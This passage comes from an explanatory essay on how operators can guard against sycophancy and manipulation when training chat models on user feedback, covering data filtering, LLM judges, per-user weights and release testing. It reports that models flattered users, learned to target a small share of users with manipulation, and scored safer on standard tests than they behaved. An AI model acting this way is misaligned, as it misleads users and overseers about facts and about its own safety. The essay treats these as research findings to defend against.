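Filtering works best when the operator knows exactly what to look for, as Peng and colleagues did when they relabelled the complaints about justified refusals. Han and colleagues' reward model also learned from users' hearts to penalise some justified refusals. Screening the data with a small safety classifier barely helped, and the researchers relied on a separate safety reward. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. Mixing in ordinary safety data hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

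The operator could also have a model judge each comment by written principles, such as "follow wishes about style, but check claims of fact". Part of this is feasible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader first decides whether the user's claim is valid, then whether the answer should have challenged it, and it matched human judgements on about 92% of test items. But well-meaning principles can make a model more sycophantic. The researchers picked values that seemed likely to make an LLM judge favour sycophancy, including empathy and supportiveness, and trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed them. Emphasising them led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The instructions should therefore state what to do when being supportive conflicts with being accurate.

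Separate weights for each user would stop one person's malicious or mistaken comments from affecting anyone else, but they wouldn't protect the engineer from her own false beliefs. Williams and colleagues expect user-specific models to make manipulation worse because they adapt more closely to each person. Pooling users' feedback also gives limited protection, because their model learned to single out 2% of users. An operator could reduce both risks by training each user's weights only on comments about style, though a preference for a warmer tone might still make the model somewhat more flattering.

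The last safeguard is to ask users again later. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A month after indexing all 40 columns, the engineer may have noticed that orders take longer to save, but she may not have connected this to the indexes. Most of the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs still held them, so asking whether they liked the answer might only have brought more praise. It would be better to ask the engineer about something she can check, such as how long a write takes now.

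The operator can also test the model without asking users. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests before release and block a launch over bad behaviour even if users in trials liked the model. An operator that trains on comments could do the same after every update, testing the model on questions with known answers, including some the user has previously got wrong.
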